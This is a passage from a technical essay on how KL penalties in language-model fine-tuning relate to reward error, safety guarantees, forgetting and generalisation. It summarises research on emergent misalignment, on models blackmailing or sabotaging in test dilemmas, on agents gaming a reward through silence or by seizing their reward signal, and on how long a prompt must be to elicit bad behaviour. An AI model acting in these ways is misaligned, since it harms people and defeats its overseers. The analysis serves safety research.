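Control engineers had studied a related game in which the adversary changes the distribution of the noise, within a limit on its KL divergence from the expected one (Petersen, James and Dupuis, 2000, *Minimax optimal control of stochastic uncertain systems with relative entropy constraints*). *Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) shows that the best controller for this game minimises the average exponential of the cost, which makes it averse to risk. The same inequality underlies both results, but the KL divergence restrains the adversary here and the model in fine-tuning. In the framework of Bhole and colleagues,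 protection against bad replies requires a negative κ, which a KL penalty on the model's own choices does not provide. The penalty therefore protects against a wrong reward but not against users or tools that behave unexpectedly.

Real reward errors often fall outside the adversary's set, which requires an exponential moment of at most 1. An error that varies but averages zero over base outputs has an exponential moment above 1, so even an unbiased reward network fails this condition. A normal error with standard deviation s must average −s²/(2β) or less, so the network must underrate outputs on average. No heavy-tailed error meets the condition, whatever its average.

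Adding a constant to the reward does not change the model, so we can shift any light-tailed error into the set, which lowers the guarantee by β log E_p[exp(h/β)]. In the example with independent normal rewards and errors, this leaves a guaranteed gain of v/(2β), half the actual gain. For the rare class at D = 20β, the shift is 6.2β, which equals the whole penalised score, so the outputs are guaranteed only to be no worse than the base model's.

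A developer would also have to know the exponential moment, and estimating it can take exponentially many samples, as in importance sampling. In the rare-class example the moment is 486, but an estimate from 10,000 expert judgements of base outputs would almost certainly be 1.

### Remedies and the assumptions behind them

Each remedy replaces the assumption that the reward is correct with another assumption. The last column of the table applies each remedy to the rare class that the network overrates by 20β.

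| Remedy | What it assumes | Effect on the rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling β | The error has a light tail | Share falls from 99.8% to 2.2% |
| Limiting the reward's range | True rewards differ by no more than this range | Share stays below 1% if the range is at most 9.2β |
| Chi-squared penalty | Small mean squared error on base outputs | Share is 0.002% |
| Averaging many reward networks | Their errors are independent and average zero | None if the networks share the error |
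| Conservative reward | A valid bound on the error for every output | Removes the advantage if the bound covers the error |
| Mixing surrogate rewards | Together they reveal the true reward, and steering is mild | None unless some surrogate recognises the class |

Limiting the reward's range rules out catastrophic Goodhart but can introduce another error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. Real profits are heavy-tailed, so a capped reward gives the agent no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

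A chi-squared penalty, which Huang and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, makes average accuracy sufficient. The chi-squared divergence is χ²(q || p) = E_p[(q/p)²] − 1, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_q[h] − E_p[h] ≤ √( Var_p(h) χ²(q || p) ).

The error's variance on base outputs now limits its effect, with no exponential moment. This divergence also belongs to the family that Brekelmans and colleagues analyse. If the penalty is ½β χ²(q || p), the optimal model is

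q(x) = p(x) [ 1 + (r̂(x) − E_p[r̂])/β ],

provided that the bracket is never negative. The reward now multiplies probabilities linearly instead of exponentially. A class that the network overrates by 20β becomes 21 times as common, whereas the KL penalty multiplies its odds by 485 million.

The same restraint also limits rare outputs that are truly good. In the three-output example, C gets 3.7% of the probability instead of 11.9%. A developer who wants a model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves would have to make β extremely small, which brings back much of the risk. The linear equation for desirability no longer holds either.

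Averaging reward networks reduces random errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with n networks the loss of true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, if each network is right on average over training runs. They acknowledge that this result does not cover systematic bias. Networks that learn from the same comparisons probably share many biases, such as a preference for long answers, and averaging does not remove them.

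Conservative rewards subtract an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose the developer knows a function w(x) that is at least as large as |h(x)| for every output, and trains on r̂ − w. This reward never exceeds the true one, so the same chain of inequalities as for the first bound gives

J(trained model) ≥ J(p*) − 2 E_{p*}[w].

The uncertainty now matters only on outputs the ideal model would produce. The trained model gains nothing by moving to outputs that nobody has checked, because w is large there. According to Aouad and colleagues, earlier work on linear rewards proved a similar result for learning from comparisons. A model trained on the best-fitting reward can fail, but a pessimistic version succeeds if the data cover the right answers. Finding a valid w is difficult for a neural network, because a network that overrates an unfamiliar class may also assign it low uncertainty.

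Sargood and colleagues prove a limit on how closely any combination of surrogate rewards can match the true reward. Its mean squared error is at least the average variance of the true reward among outputs with the same surrogate scores. Reducing this minimum error requires more informative surrogates, not more expert judgements. Their guarantees on true reward also hold only for large β. In an experiment on predicting how drug molecules bind to proteins, steering with five surrogates instead of physical constraints alone raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically valid from 61.8% to 64.5%, but lowered the share that were physically valid from 98.3% to 91.8%.

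Most of these remedies are meant to keep the model where the reward is reliable. They rely on the assumption that the base model's usual outputs are safe, which fails if the base model itself can behave badly.

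## What staying close to the base model guarantees

The KL penalty limits what fine-tuning can change, so developers often treat it as a safety device. A base model mostly behaves like the people whose text it learned from, so a fine-tuned model that stays close to it should too. But the penalty can't remove anything the base model already does, and it allows large increases in behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

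### Behaviour that a finite penalty leaves in place

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, and let A be any set of outputs, such as those that help with a crime. In the tilted distribution, each output in A has a weight of at least exp(r_min/β), and Z is at most exp(r_max/β). Therefore

p*(A) ≥ p(A) exp(−R/β).

In the earlier example of a harmful output with a 10-point penalty at β = 1, the resulting rate of one in 22 million is the lowest this reward range allows. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would still produce about 45 harmful answers in that time. A smaller β lowers this minimum but also magnifies errors in the reward.

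Only an infinite penalty removes the behaviour. If outputs in A have a reward of minus infinity and all others have equal reward, the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on avoiding A. The desirability of a partial output is then the probability that the base model completes it to an output outside A. Probabilists call the resulting optimal next-token rule Doob's h-transform. In the two-step tree from the section on language models, forbidding bad endings raises the probability of starting with B from 10% to 47%.

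Conditioning the base model on avoiding a behaviour A gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the base model is −log(1 − p(A)). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that no other distribution satisfying the constraint has a smaller divergence. For a behaviour with base probability one in a thousand, the divergence is 0.001 nats, almost the same as for the 10-point penalty. Removing such a behaviour completely therefore adds little divergence, but it requires a test that recognises every instance. If a classifier misses 1% of the harmful outputs, harm still occurs about once in 100,000 tries. A language model also can't represent the exclusion exactly, because its output layer gives every token a positive probability, so a developer has to discard forbidden outputs outside the network.

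### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A small remaining probability matters more if users can raise it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions they can. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is writing. If each sentence of the prompt is on average at least d nats more likely under the bad component, the log-odds of that component rise by at least d per sentence. A prompt of about

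(1/d) ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

sentences then brings the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, within ε of the bad component's level.

For Llama 2 models, the estimated log(1/α) is 18 to 30 and the estimated d is 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a length of one to seven sentences. In a test on the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the fitted values predicted about three sentences, close to the length that worked.

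Together, this formula and the lower bound show that a finite penalty helps little in this setting. A reward range of R adds at most R/β to log(1/α), so a range of 10β lengthens the required prompt by only 0.5 to 2 sentences. Picking the best of n answers adds (log n)/d sentences. Wolf and colleagues also found that d was about five times smaller for a model without RLHF. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger.

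The theorem's assumptions are open to challenge. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires a bad component that stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable sentence after sentence. Wolf and colleagues could not extract such a component from a real model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly.

The theorem also treats the prompt as text that the model might have written, whereas the KL-penalised objective applies the reward to the answer given the prompt. Suppose a prompt makes the base model misbehave 99.9% of the time. If the reward includes a penalty of 10β for misbehaving, the exact optimum misbehaves on that prompt only 4% of the time, however the user found it. The theorem is therefore more relevant to trained networks that miss this optimum on unusual prompts. It doesn't cover a filter that can refuse to answer, since the filter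 gives zero probability to whatever it recognises.

### What a KL budget allows

The other concern is behaviour that the base model almost never shows. Suppose a fine-tuned model q has a divergence of K nats from the base model. Sorting outputs into A and everything else can only reduce the divergence, so

K ≥ q(A) log( q(A)/p(A) ) + (1 − q(A)) log( (1 − q(A))/(1 − p(A)) ).

The terms that contain only q(A) add up to at least −log 2, and the term with 1 − p(A) is never negative. Rearranging gives

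q(A) ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p(A)).

The guarantee is weak because the divergence needed to produce a behaviour grows only logarithmically with the behaviour's rarity. The table gives the smallest divergence at which a model can show a behaviour in a given share of its outputs.

| Base probability of the behaviour | 1% of outputs | Half of outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.01 nats | 2.8 nats | 6.9 nats |
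| One in a million | 0.08 nats | 6.2 nats | 13.8 nats |
| One in a billion | 0.15 nats | 9.7 nats | 20.7 nats |

A limit of 10 nats on divergence from the base model allows a model to do in half of its answers something that the base model does in one answer in a billion. The penalty averages the divergence over prompts, so a model that diverges by 9.7 nats on one prompt in a hundred and not at all on the others has an average divergence of less than 0.1 nats.

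Limiting how much any output's probability can grow gives a much stronger guarantee than limiting the KL divergence alone. Picking the best of n samples multiplies the probability of any behaviour by at most n, and the resulting distribution has a divergence from the base model of about log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 60,000, the largest number that Gao and colleagues used, the divergence is about 10 nats. That divergence alone would allow a one-in-a-billion behaviour to reach a probability of about one half, but best-of-n sampling can raise it only to about one in 17,000. The exact tilted distribution multiplies any probability by at most exp(R/β), the factor from the section on computation, which is a useful limit only when β is not too small. A trained network that misses the optimum may exceed both limits. Gao and colleagues warn that very small, well-targeted changes to a model could alter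 its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

### How far real training moves

Papers often report divergence as an average per token. These averages look small, but the divergence for a whole answer is the sum over its tokens. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), most fine-tuning runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the model they started from. At 0.3 nats per token, an answer passes 9.7 nats by its 33rd token. The safety and helpfulness rewards in these experiments fell as the divergence grew.

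*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports a smaller divergence for looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. In a successful run on school mathematics, the divergence grew from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on harder problems, it reached only 0.003, and the model hardly changed. If these figures are per token, the total divergence for an answer in the successful run reaches 9.7 nats after about 115 tokens. If they are totals per answer, the budget bound is much more informative, limiting a one-in-a-billion behaviour to less than 1% of answers.

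Averaging the divergence over tokens also hides where the change occurs. The average can stay low even when a few changed tokens redirect a long answer. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Even without a KL penalty, more than 83% of token positions had almost the same distribution as before. In a more conservatively trained version, the figure was over 98%. The remaining positions accounted for the improvement. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's answers gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, and a similarly small number of base-model tokens inserted into the trained model's answers eliminated it.

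A developer can estimate in advance how far the exact optimum lies from the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculate this divergence from the rewards of base-model samples, and their estimates typically stabilized with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt. Small β requires more samples, for the reasons given in the section on estimation.

### When the base model only imitates people

The budget bound compares the fine-tuned model with the base model, but people trust the base model only because it imitates humans. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that a model close to an imitator is not necessarily close to the people being imitated.

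KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted people never take some action, while the base model and the fine-tuned model both take it once in a million tries. The people's divergence from the base model is about a millionth of a nat, and the fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model is zero, but the fine-tuned model's divergence from the people is infinite. Safety depends on this third divergence, whereas training the base model to imitate the people reduces the first and the KL penalty limits the second.

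Cohen and colleagues' main argument is that a careful imitator cannot reliably predict what people would do in an unfamiliar situation, so it has to give some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then find those actions and make them common. Cohen and colleagues add that policies with nearly maximal reward tend to have short descriptions, and that an imitator that gives more weight to simple explanations is especially unlikely to rule out simple behaviour. They also assume that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could obtain it by seizing control of its own reward signal.

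A version of this has been proved for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation and halves an explanation's initial weight for each extra bit in its program. For any program that predicts human actions well, a slightly longer program makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then switches to a policy with nearly maximal reward. No data collected before the event can distinguish the two programs. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, at least about 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's weight stays on programs that switch. An agent that follows the switched policy therefore diverges from the predictor by at most about 0.69Δ nats in total, however long it runs.

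More training data barely helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How much the theorem matters depends on Δ and on how long the agent runs. The extra program has to specify the reward, the event and a search for a good policy. If that takes 1,000 bits, the limit is about 690 nats, far more than a short conversation would use. An agent that may diverge by 0.001 nats per token reaches that limit after about 690,000 tokens. The theorem therefore matters more for long-running agents than for chatbots. Solomonoff induction also counts a program's length but not its running time. A real network can't search exhaustively for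 the best policy within a few tokens, even if the instruction to do so is short, and it need not give such a policy any weight in its predictions.

Cohen and colleagues ran a test with Mixtral, a language model that had not been fine-tuned. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small network scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's network enforced a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats on its total divergence from the base model per episode.

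With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student said nothing in return, and its empty replies counted as neutral, scoring 0.5. Short turns fitted more rewards into the episode, and the agent even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget on the first few silent turns, after which the base model assigned high probability to further silence. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but less completely. GPT-3.5 Turbo, comparing pairs of transcripts, judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

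When the agent had a longer conversation with the same total divergence budget, the share of silent turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20 nats, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor total divergence instead of divergence per token.

The experiment supports the claims that an imitator allows simple, unhelpful behaviour and that reinforcement learning can exploit this. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not test whether high-reward policies are simple in general. Because the reward was poor, the result also illustrates reward error.

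They infer from the 10-nat runs that the agent diverged further from real conversations than from the base model. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a persistently silent teacher would have to appear in one of every 22,000 real conversations for the two divergences to be equal, and they consider that frequency implausibly high. This calculation assumes that the agent is silent in every conversation. If it were silent in only half of them, the real frequency could be as low as one in two billion with a divergence of 10 nats. The inference is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it.

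Replacing KL with another distance may make matters worse. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that any action with zero probability under the base model still has zero probability after steering. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the developer limits total variation instead, the only actions that become more likely are those with maximal expected reward, even when the base model imitates people perfectly.

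As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose the pessimistic imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities may then add up to less than one, and the imitator asks a human for help with the remaining probability. As long as the set contains the correct model, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, so any model within K nats of the imitator is also within K nats of the person. The paper proves that the correct model stays in the set with high probability if the criterion for inclusion is loose enough. Nobody has a practical version for language models. Cohen and colleagues also note that staying close to human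 behaviour could limit how far the agent surpasses human performance.

### Forgetting

Better evidence supports the claim that staying close to the base model preserves its abilities. Fine-tuning on one task often makes a model worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model to pick up a can. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, with reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail reward without a KL penalty. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better.

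The best predictor of forgetting was KL(p || q), the divergence of the base model p from the fine-tuned model q, measured on the new task's prompts. A curve based on this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71% in the language models. The size of the change in the network's weights was a much poorer predictor. In the small task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the base model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the distribution a model learns matters more than the algorithm.

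Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the result to the source of the training data. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already gives, while supervised fine-tuning may pull the model towards answers it would never have given. They also prove that, for pass-or-fail rewards and a suitable class of policies, training reaches the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. The proof treats training as a series of exact projections, but ordinary gradient ascent can behave differently. In the earlier example with two correct answers, gradient ascent reached 99% accuracy at a divergence of about 1.0 nats, while the closest policy with that accuracy has a divergence of 0.86 nats.

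Later studies found a looser relationship. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), the correlation between KL(p || q) and forgetting across models, methods and datasets was 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs per combination of model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests that damage to the network's internal circuits may explain some of the forgetting that the output divergence does not account for.

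Reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the base model even without a KL penalty, so none of this shows that adding one prevents forgetting. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), forgetting with a standard algorithm was 22.9% without the penalty and 20.0% with it, a difference smaller than the reported uncertainty. A penalty can still stabilise training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO's error rose during training on sparse rewards unless the objective included a KL term, but that term measured distance from a recent version of the model, not from a trusted base model.

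In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model whose accuracy on new problems had begun to fall while its training reward kept rising. They restarted training from the best checkpoint and penalised divergence from that checkpoint. With β between 0.001 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. With β = 1, it prevented the decline but also stopped further learning. For comparison, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used β = 0.001.

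Huang and colleagues trace the failure to the direction of the divergence. The penalty uses KL(q || p), which penalizes a model heavily for producing outputs that the reference rarely produces, but only lightly for abandoning outputs that the reference often produces. Raising β greatly reduced KL(q || p) but had much less effect on KL(p || q). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) had earlier tested penalties in both directions on an 8-billion-parameter model and found similar results. That model stayed close to its base, and the paper predicted that the two directions might differ in longer runs. To address the failure, Huang and colleagues add a correct answer from the reference model to each group of training samples, so that the model keeps training on solutions it might otherwise stop producing.

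The direction of the KL divergence also matters for safety. The model in the first section that discards half of the base model's outputs has a KL(q || p) of only 0.69 nats, but its KL(p || q) is infinite. A model that moves half of its outputs to a one-in-a-billion behaviour has a KL(q || p) of 9.7 nats, but its KL(p || q) is only 0.69. KL(p || q), which best predicts forgetting, therefore barely increases when a model acquires a dangerous new behaviour, and the model can keep all its old abilities while acquiring it.

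## Behaviour on prompts outside the training set

The tilted distribution is defined for every prompt, including prompts that nobody has written yet, and control theory finds it one prompt at a time. Write c for the prompt and x for the answer. For each c, the problem is to choose the distribution q(·|c) that maximises

J_c(q) = E_q[r(c, x)] − β KL( q(·|c) || p(·|c) ).

The choice for one prompt puts no constraint on the choice for another. Training solves a different problem. It adjusts a single set of weights θ, which determines the answers to all prompts at once, to maximise an average over the prompts that the developer has chosen:

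Σ_c w(c) J_c(q_θ),

where w(c) is the share of prompt c in training. By the shortfall identity, the trained model scores below the best conceivable model by

β Σ_c w(c) KL( q_θ(·|c) || p*(·|c) ).

A prompt with w(c) = 0 drops out of this sum, so a model can attain the maximum whatever it answers to prompts outside the training set. The optimum is unique only on prompts with positive weight. Training also applies the KL penalty only to those prompts, so the previous section's bounds on new behaviour hold only for prompts on which someone has measured the divergence. The objective constrains answers to rare training prompts only weakly. If the total shortfall from the maximum is 0.01β and one kind of prompt makes up a millionth of the training set, the average divergence from the optimum on that kind could reach 10,000 nats.

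If a developer could set the policy for each prompt separately, training would not change the base model's answers to prompts outside the training set. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training also affects its answers to new ones. Developers rely on this because most prompts a deployed model receives are new, but the control problem does not determine how training changes those answers.

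A small example shows how much freedom training can leave in the weights. A model chooses between an accurate answer with reward 2 and an inaccurate one with reward 0. The base model gives both answers equal probability, and β = 1. The log-odds of the accurate answer are θ₁ + θ₂ if it is the more flattering of the two, and θ₁ − θ₂ if it is the less flattering. In every training prompt, the accurate answer is the more flattering one, so any weights with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 are exactly optimal.

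| Weights (θ₁, θ₂) | Accurate answers on training prompts | Accurate answers when accuracy is unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

No measurement on the training prompts can distinguish the first model, which optimises for accuracy, from the last, which optimises for flattery. The reward is correct on every prompt, including the new ones, so this failure is separate from the reward errors discussed earlier. Gradient ascent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) because the training data favours neither weight.

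### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in real networks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer ordinary coding requests with insecure code, then asked it questions unrelated to code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) recounts that the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected for interesting behaviour, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

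This was supervised fine-tuning, without the KL-penalised objective, but it likewise gave the later questions no weight. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The insecure version was significantly worse on both seeds in only two models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. In three more, it was significantly worse on only one seed. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the gap on a ten-point scale was 0.99 with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 with the other. Significance on one seed out of two is weak evidence of a real difference between seeds, but we would expect it if the training data did not determine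 how the model responds to these prompts.

Checkpoints saved during training give better evidence. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task by step 8 of 40 and still behaved no worse than the secure version on unrelated prompts. Its behaviour on those prompts then deteriorated sharply. Stopping early avoided this deterioration in five of the seven runs that showed it, while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Two checkpoints from the same run can therefore perform almost equally well on the trained task but behave very differently on other prompts.

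*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect more widely, reporting lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. The two open models have 235 and 397 billion parameters, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that larger models are more susceptible. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect brittle. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. With lengths equalised, the models could move repeatedly between aligned and misaligned behaviour.

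Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 chat prompts through each model before the harmful fine-tuning and measured how far its internal activations were from those for the training data. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers to it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They calculated this from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the best layer in each case, so the figure overstates how well one can predict a single answer. Format also mattered, as rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

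### Penalties and extra prompts

A developer can try to limit the spread by penalising divergence on the training prompts or by adding other prompts. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared both in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. The first two columns of results average over these four datasets. The last column shows accuracy on a harmless task, algebra with the meanings of the arithmetic symbols swapped.

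| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | Accuracy on swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30% |
| With a KL penalty on training prompts | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% |
| With 5% ordinary chat examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 29% |
| With 5% selected chat examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36% |

The KL penalty cut misalignment by more than 90% on questions where it was not applied. The objective does not guarantee this, but presumably smaller changes on the training prompts meant smaller changes to the shared weights. The penalty also nearly halved what the model learned in the trained domain and prevented it from learning the swapped algebra at all, though it did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The selected chat examples, to which an aligned model assigned much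 higher probability than misaligned models did, gave general questions a positive weight in training and left the narrow task intact.

Adding prompts to the training set may fix behaviour only on prompts similar to those added. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned. When an instruction asked the model to put its answer in a Python string, as in the coding data, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat examples had the same weakness.

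In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said that the user was bored on a fishing trip. Low rates of misaligned answers to standard questions, such as those Kaczér and colleagues report for added chat data, therefore may not hold on prompts that resemble the harmful examples.

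Harmless data can have similar side effects. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) shows that training a model on examples of rejecting false statements can lead it to reject true ones, and that adding examples of accepting true statements reduces the problem.

### Good examples that did not carry over

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the training data were harmful, so the training target could explain the bad behaviour. That explanation does not apply to a study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of cases. After they fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model always behaved properly, the rate fell only to 15%.

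Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate much further, to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of data. But training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues point out that such training is risky because it hides a problem from the test without removing it.

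A quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice, generalised further. Three million tokens of it matched the result of the 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas and produced the best overall score on the audit. This depended heavily on the quality of the answers. The rate of misconduct was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

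The released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero without that training. In situations far from those dilemmas, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data, but it does show that models with similar test scores can behave very differently elsewhere.

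In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Weights as the controlled state

Control theory could in principle address the problem by treating training itself as the process to steer. The state is then the network's weights, and the control is the choice of training data. *Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* (2024) takes this approach. If example n has loss ℓ_n and data weight γ_n, a training step of size η is

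θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η Σ_n γ_n ∇ℓ_n(θ_t).

The aim is to choose the data weights that minimise a loss on some downstream task. Pontryagin's method works backwards through training, like the adjoint method for samplers. It computes a vector λ_t, the gradient of the remaining downstream loss with respect to the weights at step t. Raising γ_n slightly then lowers the downstream loss at the rate

η Σ_t λ_{t+1} · ∇ℓ_n(θ_t).

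An example is valuable if its gradients tend to point the same way as those of the downstream loss. The paper proves conditions that the best fixed data weights must satisfy, but other weights may satisfy them too, because a neural network's loss is not convex. The exponential solution of the earlier sections does not apply, since plain gradient descent has no noise for the control to act through. The downstream loss covers only the tasks the developer has chosen, so a prompt unlike any of them still has no weight in it.

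Two papers optimise training directly for low error on new data. *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (2024) derives training schedules that give the best final performance across several tasks, and *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) extends the approach to many other training decisions. Both study simple model networks in the limit of very high dimension, where a few summary quantities obey a deterministic equation and determine the error on new data. To apply the results to a language model, we would have to assume that a few numbers summarise the training of billions of weights, and that someone can specify the distribution of future prompts.

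### Worst cases over a set of prompts

Robust control replaces the average with the worst case. The developer chooses a set C of prompts and minimises the largest divergence from the optimum on any of them:

minimise over θ: max over c in C of KL( q_θ(·|c) || p*(·|c) ).

Training can minimise the largest divergence from the tilted distribution over a set of prompts C, instead of the average divergence. If the policy could differ freely from prompt to prompt, this would change nothing, because the tilted distribution is already best for every prompt. With shared weights, it prevents training from sacrificing a rare prompt to improve a common one. A model whose largest divergence is 0.01 nats meets that limit on every prompt in C, however rare. To claim this, a developer would have to find the worst prompt in C, and C would have to include the prompts that matter.

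The classical results do not extend the guarantee beyond the training prompts. If the adversary of Petersen, James and Dupuis changes the distribution of prompts instead of the noise, a KL budget of 13.8 nats allows it to make a one-in-a-million kind of prompt the only kind the model receives. However, no finite budget allows it to introduce a prompt that had probability zero in the original distribution, because the divergence would be infinite.

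An adversary who can move each prompt a short distance can reach new prompts, so a guarantee needs a limit on how fast the model's behaviour changes with distance. If the rate of misconduct changes by at most L per unit of distance, a prompt at distance d from a tested one has a rate at most Ld higher. Li and colleagues' correlation suggests that distance in a network's activations is informative, but it describes an average trend and does not provide such a limit. In the experiments of Dubiński and colleagues, a single formatting instruction raised misconduct from under 0.4% to 22.3%, which suggests that either L would have to be large or the measure of distance would have to count that instruction as a big change.

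### A prior over policies

The base model p acts as a prior over outputs for each prompt, but it does not specify how a change on one prompt should affect another. A prior over whole policies does. Let P(θ) be a distribution over weights, and let J(θ) be the average training objective. The developer chooses a distribution Q over weights to maximise

E_Q[J(θ)] − λ KL(Q || P),

where λ is the price per nat. This has the same form as the original problem, with weights in place of outputs, so the solution is again a tilt:

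Q*(θ) ∝ P(θ) exp( J(θ)/λ ).

The optimum is now unique and determines the distribution of answers to every prompt, but that distribution depends on P. In the example with accurate and flattering answers, suppose θ₁ and θ₂ are independent normal variables with mean zero under P. If their variances are equal, the optimal weights most probable under P are (1, 1), and the model gives the accurate answer 50% of the time when that answer is unflattering. If θ₁ has three times the variance of θ₂, the most probable optimal weights are (1.5, 0.5), and the figure rises to 73%.

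A standard theorem of learning theory, the PAC-Bayes bound, turns such a prior into a guarantee. Take n training prompts drawn independently from some distribution, a loss between 0 and 1, and a prior fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on new prompts from the same distribution exceeds the average training loss by at most

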